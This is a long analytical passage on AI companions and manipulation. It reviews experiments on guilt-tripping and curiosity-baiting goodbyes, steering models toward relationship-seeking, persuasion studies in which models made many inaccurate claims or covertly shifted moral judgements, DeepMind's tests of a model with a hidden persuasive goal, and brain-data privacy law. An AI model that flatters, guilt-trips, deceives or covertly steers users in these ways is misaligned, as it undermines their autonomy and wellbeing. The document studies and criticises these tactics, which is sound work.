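After the conversation, participants rated how much enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then checked whether each tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger was associated with more messages but not more time, which would fit annoyed people sending a retort and leaving. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), some participants felt guilty, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained how long they stayed.

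Ratings given afterwards are weak evidence, because whatever Jessie said next could have influenced them. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence for the finding about enjoyment. It compared only the hint with the friendly goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, the two groups expected almost the same enjoyment from continuing (57 and 58 points out of 100), but the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68. So greater enjoyment does not explain why the hint made people stay.

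That counts against the defenders' view, but it does little to support the critics'. Someone who hears that a companion has one more thing to say has a reason to stay and find out what it is. If the companion has nothing to say, it has deceived him, but a stranger could deceive him in the same way.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In three-quarters of these, people said again that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and one participant reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Most of these people had decided to leave and kept to that decision, but were slow to act on it. Some of the extra "engagement" therefore consisted of people trying to leave. A critic can fairly object that the company is exploiting manners people learned for one another's sake, but that is a different complaint from saying that they had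 stopped thinking.

Closeness did not seem to matter either. In the second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. However, fifteen minutes is too short to build much of a relationship, and the hint depends less on affection than any of the other tactics. De Freitas and colleagues accept that appeals to guilt might work better on someone with a long or intimate history with the companion.

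Users can punish a company by leaving, but they may not do so over the tactic that works best. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to give the app up. The average rating was 46 points after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint, 70 after the claim to be hurt and 43 after the hint. A company that tracked cancellations would learn to drop the restraint and the claim to be hurt, and keep the hint. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, and in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity is less likely to keep people who perceive manipulative intent. A warning might therefore protect users from hints better than market pressure does.

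### Setting the dose

Jessie's users had no time to become attached, but Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to one only once. For each person, the researchers randomized how relationship-seeking the model was, whether the conversations covered emotional topics or British policy debates, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

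They controlled the model's manner with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies. Each pair had two replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. People talked to an ordinary version of Meta's Llama model at a dose of 0, a very warm one at +1 and a cold, formal one at −1. The trials also used doses of −0.5 and +0.5.

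A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon an instruction. When simulated users demanded a different manner, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, the steering vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the apparent effect of closeness may therefore be due to the models agreeing with users more.

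People found moderately relationship-seeking models the most engaging and became most attached to them, while the full dose of relationship-seeking put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the previous year's. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

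### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it or carry on with it). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel as strong an urge to play as ever long after he has stopped enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress", or how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad their conversations for the week were over.

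In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking models and grew fonder of the others. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

Users' desire for the AI grew over the month. Their separation distress averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking models. People who had used those models were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

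People came to enjoy the AI less but did not miss it less, which suggests that closeness did more than make conversation pleasant. Kirk and colleagues consider the innocent explanation that this resembles a good marriage, in which excitement fades while attachment deepens. They doubt that it applies here, because people's sense of being understood by the AI also declined, and declined faster with the warmer models.

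The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. The trial measured separation distress with a single statement, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. People can also miss something without being any worse at deciding whether to return to it. The trial could not show how often people would have come back by choice, because it paid them to do so. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, but overall, those with relationship-seeking models were no more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones.

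Averages might hide a vulnerable group, so the researchers also looked at individuals. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Among people who discussed their feelings with a warm model, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold model. The classification counted any rise or fall, however slight, so these figures are not rates of addiction.

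### A month of conversation

The month of conversations did people no discernible good. At the end, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models had the same emotional health as those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones, and the confidence interval excluded a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. The relationship-seeking models left people in a slightly better mood right after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy. Judging by those who had only one conversation, this was probably because the debaters improved, not because the others got worse. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to talk once or for a month.

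Giving the AI a memory had no effect on participants' wellbeing and made them only slightly more likely to see the AI as a friend, even though they could easily tell whether it remembered them. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. People also tended to think that the relationship-seeking models remembered them even when those models had no memory. Deleting a companion's records would protect users' secrets, but on this evidence it would do little to weaken their attachment.

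A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had less effect on how people felt. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also varied whether the conversations were personal. Neither the format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use (compulsive use with harmful results). People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but that doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. As Fang and colleagues point out, loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use.

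The results of the two trials are compatible. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship, which an engaging voice may not change, and their sample was twice as large, so they were better able to detect a difference of a few points. Both trials enrolled only adults, and they provide little evidence about the teenagers and people in crisis at the centre of lawsuits over users' deaths.

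### What people come to believe about the AI

Relationship-seeking behaviour did change one belief, about the AI itself. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated AI assistants 11 points higher out of 100 for how conscious they seemed than the relationship-avoiding group did. They were also 5 points more inclined to think that such systems really are conscious and have feelings. Most participants still disagreed, and a single conversation was not enough to produce this 5-point difference.

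This is the best evidence so far that a companion's manner can change a belief without good reason. The warm and cold models were the same Llama model at different doses, and presumably changing the dose did not make it more or less conscious. So people's beliefs depended on a setting the researchers chose, which had no bearing on whether those beliefs were true. The users were not foolish, because a claim to have feelings would be good evidence if a person made it, and they had no way of knowing about the dose.

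It also suggests how closeness could distort a decision while leaving a person's reasoning intact. If the man has come to believe his companion can suffer, he has what he sees as a good reason to stay when it says his leaving hurts, and he may weigh that reason well. According to Fang and colleagues, earlier research found that emotional dependence on Replika often involves seeing the chatbot as having needs and emotions that the user must attend to. A warning that companions use emotional appeals would not help such a user much, because he doesn't see the appeal as a tactic. He would need to be persuaded that the system isn't hurt when he leaves.

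### Facts, tailoring and rapport

Most experiments on persuasion have used chatbots that were new to the participants. The largest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, also published in *Science*), compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

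Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also to their age, gender and party, added an average of 0.4 points and never more than 1. The strategy closest to rapport was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them. It did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

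Giving people facts is a respectable way to change their minds, but one of the most effective models made over 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information, and nobody can assess that many in nine minutes. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% when the model had other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up did not improve its results. Accuracy probably fell because models that make as many claims as they can start to run out of true ones.

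Hackenburg and colleagues also built a scoring model much like those Meta uses for its AI characters. It predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion and chose the best of at least 12 at every turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. A company that already had such a model for raising engagement could retrain it to select replies that change opinions or lead to purchases.

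Chatbots can also influence people's political preferences when people know the chatbot's purpose. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). About six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*). Here, too, the facts were not always accurate, especially when the chatbots argued for right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

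Tailoring messages to individuals may work less well in politics than in most other areas. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites experiments in which Matz and colleagues matched messages to people's personalities in consumer marketing, health and politics, and found that matching made the messages more persuasive. Even so, none of this research suggests that an AI needs to know someone intimately to change their mind.

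### Changing what people do

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) casts some doubt on the emphasis on facts. The study measured whether people would sign a real petition after talking to an AI, as well as whether they agreed with it. The conversations raised signing by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and how much people had learned predicted the change in their opinions but not in their behaviour.

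That matters for companions because they usually try to get a user to do something, such as stay another half hour, buy a subscription or skip a concert, which doesn't require changing the user's opinions. If information explains why people change their minds but not why they act, then the finding that rapport is a poor way to change political opinions is weak evidence about whether it could get someone to act.

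Feelings seem to be involved when people give money. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of chatbots that asked for charitable donations, people gave €0.52 more for each additional point of positive feeling they reported. This is only a correlation, and people in a good mood may be more generous to anyone who asks.

An empathetic chatbot can also persuade people without their knowledge. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to act as an empathetic and neutral ethics coach while subtly pushing people's judgements of immoral acts in a set direction, without revealing that direction. People's judgements changed, and the change lasted. The chatbot was also instructed to raise serious moral considerations, such as foreseeable harm, so it is hard to know whether the empathy or the considerations changed their judgements.

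Other persuasive effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the accompanying studies of attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a later survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found more persistence, with 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month. Fading gives people some protection from a chatbot they use once, but much less from a companion that can return to the subject every evening.

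### The missing experiment

No published experiment tests persuasion by a companion to which the user is already attached. Jessie's users had known the chatbot for at most 15 minutes, and the voters had not used theirs before. Kirk and colleagues' participants had time to become attached, but the published results do not cover attempts to persuade them. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer because its dataset follows people through repeated persuasive conversations with AI, but debating a chatbot repeatedly is not the same as being attached to a companion.

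To find out whether closeness to a companion system weakens deliberation, researchers would have to vary the quality of the argument as well as the relationship. Showing that attached users are easier to persuade would not be enough, because people often have good reason to trust friends more than strangers, and a companion that has given sound advice for a year has earned some trust. Suppose an unfamiliar chatbot shifts people's views by 10 points with a strong argument and 2 points with a weak one. If their own companion shifts them by 14 and 6 points, the gap is still 8 points, so they trust the companion more whatever it says but distinguish good arguments from bad ones as well as before. If it shifts them by 12 and 10 points, the gap has shrunk to 2, and the quality of the argument barely affects them. Only this second result would show that closeness weakens deliberation.

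The simplest experiment would recruit people who already have AI companions and randomly decide whether each message came from their own companion or from a chatbot they had never used. The wording would have to be identical, since a warmer model's messages might also contain different arguments or more flattery. Some messages should include a request for action, such as going to bed or giving away part of a payment, because what changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. Researchers would also have to choose harmless subjects, get consent beforehand and explain the deception afterwards. Users might well resent learning that their companion's messages had been scripted.

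Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could show whether four weeks with a warmer AI model makes people easier to influence. They randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each participant's AI was. Each week, participants discussed with it moral dilemmas, whether to give some of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. The researchers have reserved those results for a separate paper. The comparison would still be limited, because the researchers chose the AI and paid people to talk to it, and participants' attachments were much milder than those of users who grieved for Replika or GPT-4o. Testing stronger attachments would probably require help from a company like Meta, which already runs randomised tests on users of its AI characters.

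## Where persuasion ends: rival tests on six cases

No definition of manipulation satisfies everyone, but philosophers and developers have proposed several tests for telling it apart from persuasion. The easiest way to compare them is to apply them all to the same cases.

Three of the cases involve neural devices. A woman with depression has an implant that automatically lifts her mood, and it does so while she is deciding whether to buy a £3,000 piano. A paralysed man is using a speech implant to talk about an election. He gets as far as "The government should", the implant's language model suggests "cut taxes", and he accepts. A student's headset offers her a paid upgrade when her attention is low.

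The other cases involve AI companions. One tells a man that it hurts when he leaves. Another gives a user who is attached to it accurate arguments for voting for a candidate, but none against. A third tells a woman whose mole has changed shape, "I care about you and I'm worried. Please call your doctor tomorrow."

Douglas would check whether the process that changes someone's mind responds to reasons for the change. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would check whether the influence is hidden. Noggle would check whether it tricks someone into a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. On accounts of pressure, the test is whether it leaves the person worse off for refusing. People who favour duties of loyalty would look for an abuse of trust. The last test is whether the person would accept the influence after learning how it worked. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic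 wants its Claude models to behave, contains a version of this test. If the model expects someone to be upset on learning how it influenced them, that is a red flag for manipulation.

In the table, "fail" means the test counts against the influence. The verdicts don't depend on whether anyone intended the influence, because an AI system may have no intentions.

| Case | Reasons | Hiddenness | Trickery | Pressure | Trust | Later reflection |
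|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood stimulator | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| Finished sentence | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| Timed offer | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Goodbye | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Candidate | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| Doctor's visit | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

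One response to this disagreement is Shlomo Cohen's view, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no set of conditions defines manipulation. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as how far it hides its workings or exploits a person's weaknesses. But counting the failures in the table would be misleading, because the tests overlap. The student would resent the offer later largely because the company hid the reason for its timing, so two of the failures have one cause. It is more useful here to follow Anne Barnhill's suggestion and identify the specific feature that makes people suspicious of an influence, then ask whether that feature is objectionable.

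### Where the tests agree

The timed offer fails every test except pressure, and every camp has a reason to object to it. Supporters of neurorights can say that the company misused the student's neural data, and Douglas can say that the timing works whether or not the upgrade is worth buying. Critics of new rights would call it exploitation. Defenders of adult choice would say that she had agreed only to get help with concentrating.

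The goodbye is nearly as clear. It passes the test of hiddenness only because the man can read every word. The philosopher Radim Belohrad would still fail it, because he thinks manipulators hide their motives. The companion appears to want to be with the man, while its developer wants him to keep using the app. The main exception is a man who has asked his companion to plead with him. Defenders of adult choice would not interfere with him.

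All sides could also accept a plainer version of the advice about the mole. "That mole has changed shape, and a doctor should look at it" gives the woman a good reason, hides nothing and claims no feelings, so it passes all six tests.

### Verdicts that depend on facts

The electrical current gave the woman with the implant no reason to want a piano. But she consented to treatment that would lift her mood, and on Douglas's view consent waives the right. The dispute is therefore about whether her consent covers effects on her shopping, which depends partly on how the current affected her judgement. If she has never played, and the piano seemed a good idea only while everything seemed a good idea, her enthusiasm was unsuitable in Noggle's sense. If she played every day until depression took away her interest, her earlier gloom was probably the mistake. A right to return the piano within two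 weeks would help her find out, since her mood would vary during that time. The verdict would also change if the implant's manufacturer earned commission on the sale, because it would then have a reason to time the stimulation to her shopping.

The finished sentence is a harder case because the suggestion may save the man effort or lead him to say something he otherwise wouldn't, and the screen looks the same either way. Under the reasons test, the difference is whether his acceptance depends on his opinion. With his permission, researchers could check this by sometimes suggesting the opposite. If, over many such sentences, he accepted "cut taxes" 90% of the time and "raise taxes" 5% of the time, he would be using the suggestions to express a view he already has. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the implant's suggestions would largely determine which view he expresses.

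The implant's ranking of possible endings can be manipulative even if the software has to rank them somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, ranking endings by how often people use them is different from adjusting the ranking to favour a party, even if both produce "cut taxes".

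Ranking by frequency may still be unfair, since a user with unusual opinions will have to correct the implant more often than a user with common ones. No experiment can show how much of that unfairness is worth accepting for faster speech. The user is the best person to decide, provided they can switch off suggestions when they talk about politics.

### Accurate arguments for a candidate

The companion that argues for a candidate says nothing false and applies no pressure, but Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, explains how it might still be manipulative. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob into doubting her pro-choice position. She gives him only accurate arguments for a conclusion she believes. Breakey still calls this "rational manipulation", because Bob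 would want to judge all the evidence he considers relevant, and Anna has secretly decided which of it he will hear.

The companion may not fit Breakey's definition exactly. The definition requires the persuader to believe her conclusion and to leave out the evidence deliberately, but a companion may have no beliefs about the candidate. It might leave out the opposing arguments because its developer instructed it to or because its training text was lopsided, and only the first omission is clearly deliberate. But Breakey does not think an argument becomes acceptable just because it fails to meet one of the conditions. A developer who promoted a candidate without believing in her would, if anything, be behaving worse than Anna.

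Breakey also requires that the other person have no compelling reason to expect the omission. Nobody expects a party's canvasser to list the candidate's faults, so canvassers can leave them out without manipulating anyone. A companion is different because an attached user probably sees it as frank and fully informed, and Breakey points out that people are more persuasive when they seem that way.

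A human friend may argue for one side over dinner too, and few people would call it manipulation, partly because her guests usually know her politics and can guess what she is leaving out. She also talks to only a few people at a time. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed about politics, in part because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. This is a good reason, but it concerns elections more than any one user's mind. If a companion changed a woman's vote with arguments she would have accepted from anyone, it might not have wronged her much, but a million such conversations could decide an election.

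The candidate case therefore depends on both a fact and a value. Nobody has tested whether attachment makes the quality of an argument matter less to a user. If it does, the companion fails the reasons test as well. Even if it doesn't, people will disagree about how balanced a companion should be. Anthropic treats balance as a default that businesses building products on Claude can turn off for some purposes.

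### Warmth in a good cause

The advice about the mole fails only the trickery test, because the companion says it is worried and, as far as anyone knows, it isn't. A good aim might seem to excuse that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case between two people. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems justified, but it would have been better to find another way. This suggests that a good aim can outweigh the wrong of manipulation without removing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo explains that the wrong remains because, even if Irving wants only what Tonya wants, he is not leaving her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

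On this view, the companion should try the truth first. Anthropic's rules would lead to the same result, since they allow accurate, relevant appeals to emotion but forbid even white lies. A companion that followed them could say "Your daughter would want you to get this checked", if that were true, but not "I lay awake worrying about you". The woman loses little if the honest appeal works just as well. If she had chest pain and refused to call an ambulance, more people would forgive a lie, because the danger would be greater and there would be no time to try anything else.

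A good aim is also a better excuse when the user shares it. Nearly everyone with a suspicious mole wants to stay healthy, so the companion is helping the woman do something she already has reason to want. The candidate's supporters may believe they are helping the country, but the voter might not agree, and she is entitled to decide for herself.

*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell AI that assists from AI that deceives when both use the same means. In the mole case, if the woman goes to the doctor because she thinks her companion worries about her, she will still think so the next time it asks her to stay online. A company cannot easily give users a false belief and ensure it affects only decisions about their health.

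### Whether disclosure helps

Rational manipulation fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it would not work if the other person understood it and had to agree to it. Disclosure therefore helps most in the candidate case. If the companion says "I'm only going to give you the case for her", the user can look elsewhere for the other side, and Breakey would no longer call this rational manipulation. The disclosure would have to be prominent, because Breakey counts evidence deliberately buried in the fine print as suppressed, and a buried disclosure is presumably no better.

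Disclosure could also help the man with the speech implant. The screen could colour words differently when they came mainly from the language model, so he would know which ones to check. Disclosure would help the woman with the mood stimulator less. A light that came on during stimulation would warn her that her enthusiasm might be temporary, but she would see it while she was still enthusiastic. A rule she made in advance, such as waiting a day before any large purchase, would protect her better.

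A notice saying "We are showing you this because you aren't concentrating" would probably ruin the timed offer, which is good evidence that the offer depends on the student's ignorance. If the notice arrived with the offer, she might not take it in. Telling the man that his companion isn't hurt would remove the deception from the goodbye, if he believed it. It might not remove the pressure, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

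Users may need help from someone other than the company. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. Such a tool could flag the companion's plea, because the tactic is in the wording. It would have more difficulty with the timed offer, whose wording may be innocent, or with arguments whose only fault is what they leave out.

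### Once and every evening

Asking a friend to stay a little longer isn't manipulation in itself, but it may become so if you keep asking until she is too tired to refuse. The philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that resisting temptation wears people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the effect he relies on, known as ego depletion, though parents know from experience that nagging sometimes works. The harm from giving in also accumulates, since losing half an hour of sleep matters little once but comes to more than 180 hours a year if it happens every night.

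Repetition can also remove the excuse of limited time. Breakey accepts that someone with little time may stick to her best arguments, but in a long or repeated discussion she will eventually have a chance to mention the rest. A companion that discusses the candidate once, for five minutes, cannot cover everything. If it returns to the subject every evening for a month and never mentions an argument against her, lack of time no longer explains the omission. Small biases in the speech implant would also matter more over time, because a year of endings that favour the same side would give the man's friends a false idea of his politics.

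Repetition sometimes weakens an influence. The man may learn to ignore a plea he has read fifty times. Repeating a good reason also isn't manipulative merely because it is unwelcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a man who keeps offering rational arguments to a woman who has made clear she doesn't want them is going too far but not manipulating her. Similarly, a companion that mentioned the mole every evening would be a nuisance but not manipulative. But if it became colder each time the woman put off the appointment, it would be applying pressure.

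### What developers measure

Developers have begun to define manipulation and test their models for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's method. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It also distinguishes "process harm", which is done by undermining someone's reasoning, whatever happens next, from "outcome harm", which occurs if the person then believes or does something against their own interests.

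This approach builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which holds that deception always involves process harm because it bypasses rational decision-making. By that standard, the companion harms the woman with the mole by pretending to be worried, even if the appointment saves her life.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, or read a set of cards on the subject. The model always had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one condition its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

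- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Yet these instructions often made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change, while maligning others and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt and fear when people were already resisting. Still, these results give companies little reason to think that an honest companion would be less persuasive.

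The results also show why a developer needs to measure both tactics and effects. Counting a model's tactics does not reveal how much it influences people. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of effects "persuasive efficacy" because it counts changed minds without distinguishing persuasion from manipulation.

The eight tactics clearly cover only one of the six cases, the goodbye that appeals to guilt. They were never meant for stimulators or headsets, but they would also miss the companion that gives accurate arguments for a candidate. The studies could not have treated one-sidedness as manipulation, because even the cards in the control condition favoured one side. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship among the settings that still need study, and each of their participants had only one conversation. Anthropic's broader standard counts selective emphasis as deception if it creates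 a false impression, but it prescribes Claude's behaviour rather than measuring it.

Google DeepMind (2025) has also added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it monitors. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, with harm on a severe scale. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little external accountability. The threshold allows for influence that builds up over several conversations, but it is too high for most of the six cases. A companion that made its users sleep half an hour less would probably fall far short of it. The companion that argues for a candidate is the most likely to reach it,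 if it talked to enough voters, but its accurate arguments would contain none of the eight tactics.

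## Laws that protect brain data

A company that wants to show a student an offer when her attention lapses needs a recording of her brain activity. A law that lets her refuse the recording, or limit its use to her studies, can protect her without defining manipulation. Chile and several US states have passed laws on brain data since 2021, and UNESCO has adopted an international standard. Most of these measures turn the broad aims of the neurorights campaign into rules about information. The dispute is over whether control over their neural data gives people control over their minds.

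### Girardi v. Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to set conditions for the use of technology on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, Guido Girardi, a physician and senator, had proposed the clause. In March 2022 he received an Insight headset he had bought from Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells the EEG headset for self-tracking and research, not as a medical device. Girardi opened an account in Emotiv's cloud, accepted its terms twice and recorded his brain activity. Because he had chosen the free licence, he could not export the recordings, which stayed on the company's servers. The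 Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) reports that the privacy policy let Emotiv share them with third parties for purposes he had not specifically approved.

Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and the sale of his brain data, and that Emotiv kept data for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts. He wanted the courts to make the company delete his recordings, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so.

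Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and had never asked it to delete anything, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any online service. It also argued that the research data was anonymous, so Chilean law treated it as statistics and data protection rules did not apply. An appeals court ruled against Girardi in May 2023, but on 9 August the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) unanimously overturned that decision.

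The court held that Emotiv needed customers' consent before turning their recordings into research data, even if the data was anonymous. A Chilean statute on research with human subjects requires express and informed consent to the research and its purpose, and accepting a product's terms did not meet that requirement. Under the ruling, a company that had gathered information for one purpose could not use it for another unless the person knew and approved.

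The judges also observed that brain activity used to be entirely private and only doctors dealt with it. They concluded that the authorities must examine a device like the Insight before anyone sells it. Chile's Public Health Institute had told the appeals court that the headset needed no authorisation, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The court also told the customs service to review the headset, because customs officials had found no import certificate for it.

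The court ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, but did not order the new privacy policy or suspension of sales he had also asked for. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset was outside the ordinary rules for medical devices. The authority that was supposed to examine the headset therefore seems to have had no obvious standard for doing so.

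### What the court did not have to decide

The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to privacy and to physical and mental integrity, although he had not claimed that the headset altered his mind. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel object to rights that lump together reading a brain and altering it, as this judgment does. Because the judges found that Emotiv violated Girardi's integrity by the way it sold the headset and handled his data, they did not need to explain how a company might violate someone's integrity by influencing them.

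Girardi had also invoked the constitutional guarantees of freedom of conscience and of property, but the court based its decision on neither. Freedom of conscience was more likely than property to raise the question of influence, which the court understandably left out because the headset only records.

Suppose Emotiv had asked Girardi for specific consent to analyse his recordings for "personalised recommendations", and he had agreed. The court's objection to undisclosed research would no longer apply. If the software then detected when he was tired and recommended the expensive licence at that moment, the judgment would do little to help him.

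The constitutional clause might help him more, because it requires technological development in general to respect mental integrity. A Chilean court could apply it to a brain stimulator, or even to an AI companion that records no brain activity. But the clause leaves the detailed conditions to legislation. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, discusses the ruling and a neurorights bill that was still pending at the time. Without such a statute, a judge would have to derive limits on influence from the phrase "mental integrity", which scholars define in at least five ways.

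### Four American definitions

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to add neural data to its privacy act (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). California followed later that year, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. All four amended existing laws, so protection depends largely on how each state defines the new category.

| State | What the definition covers | Mental states inferred from non-neural data |
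|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if someone uses or intends to use them to identify a person | Not neural data |
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Expressly excluded |
| Montana | Data captured by neurotechnology from the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
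| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Not neural data |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is all the other nerves. Because of this difference, data from Meta's wristband, which picks up the brain's commands when they reach the forearm, could be neural data in California but would not be in Connecticut. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers many state definitions too narrow for this reason.

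Colorado's condition about identification could leave some brain recordings unprotected. For example, an attention headband estimates whether a student is concentrating, and its maker already knows who she is from her account. If the company never uses the recording to identify her, it can argue that the recording is not sensitive data. The condition makes sense for fingerprints, which are dangerous mainly because they identify people, but brain recordings are dangerous for other reasons.

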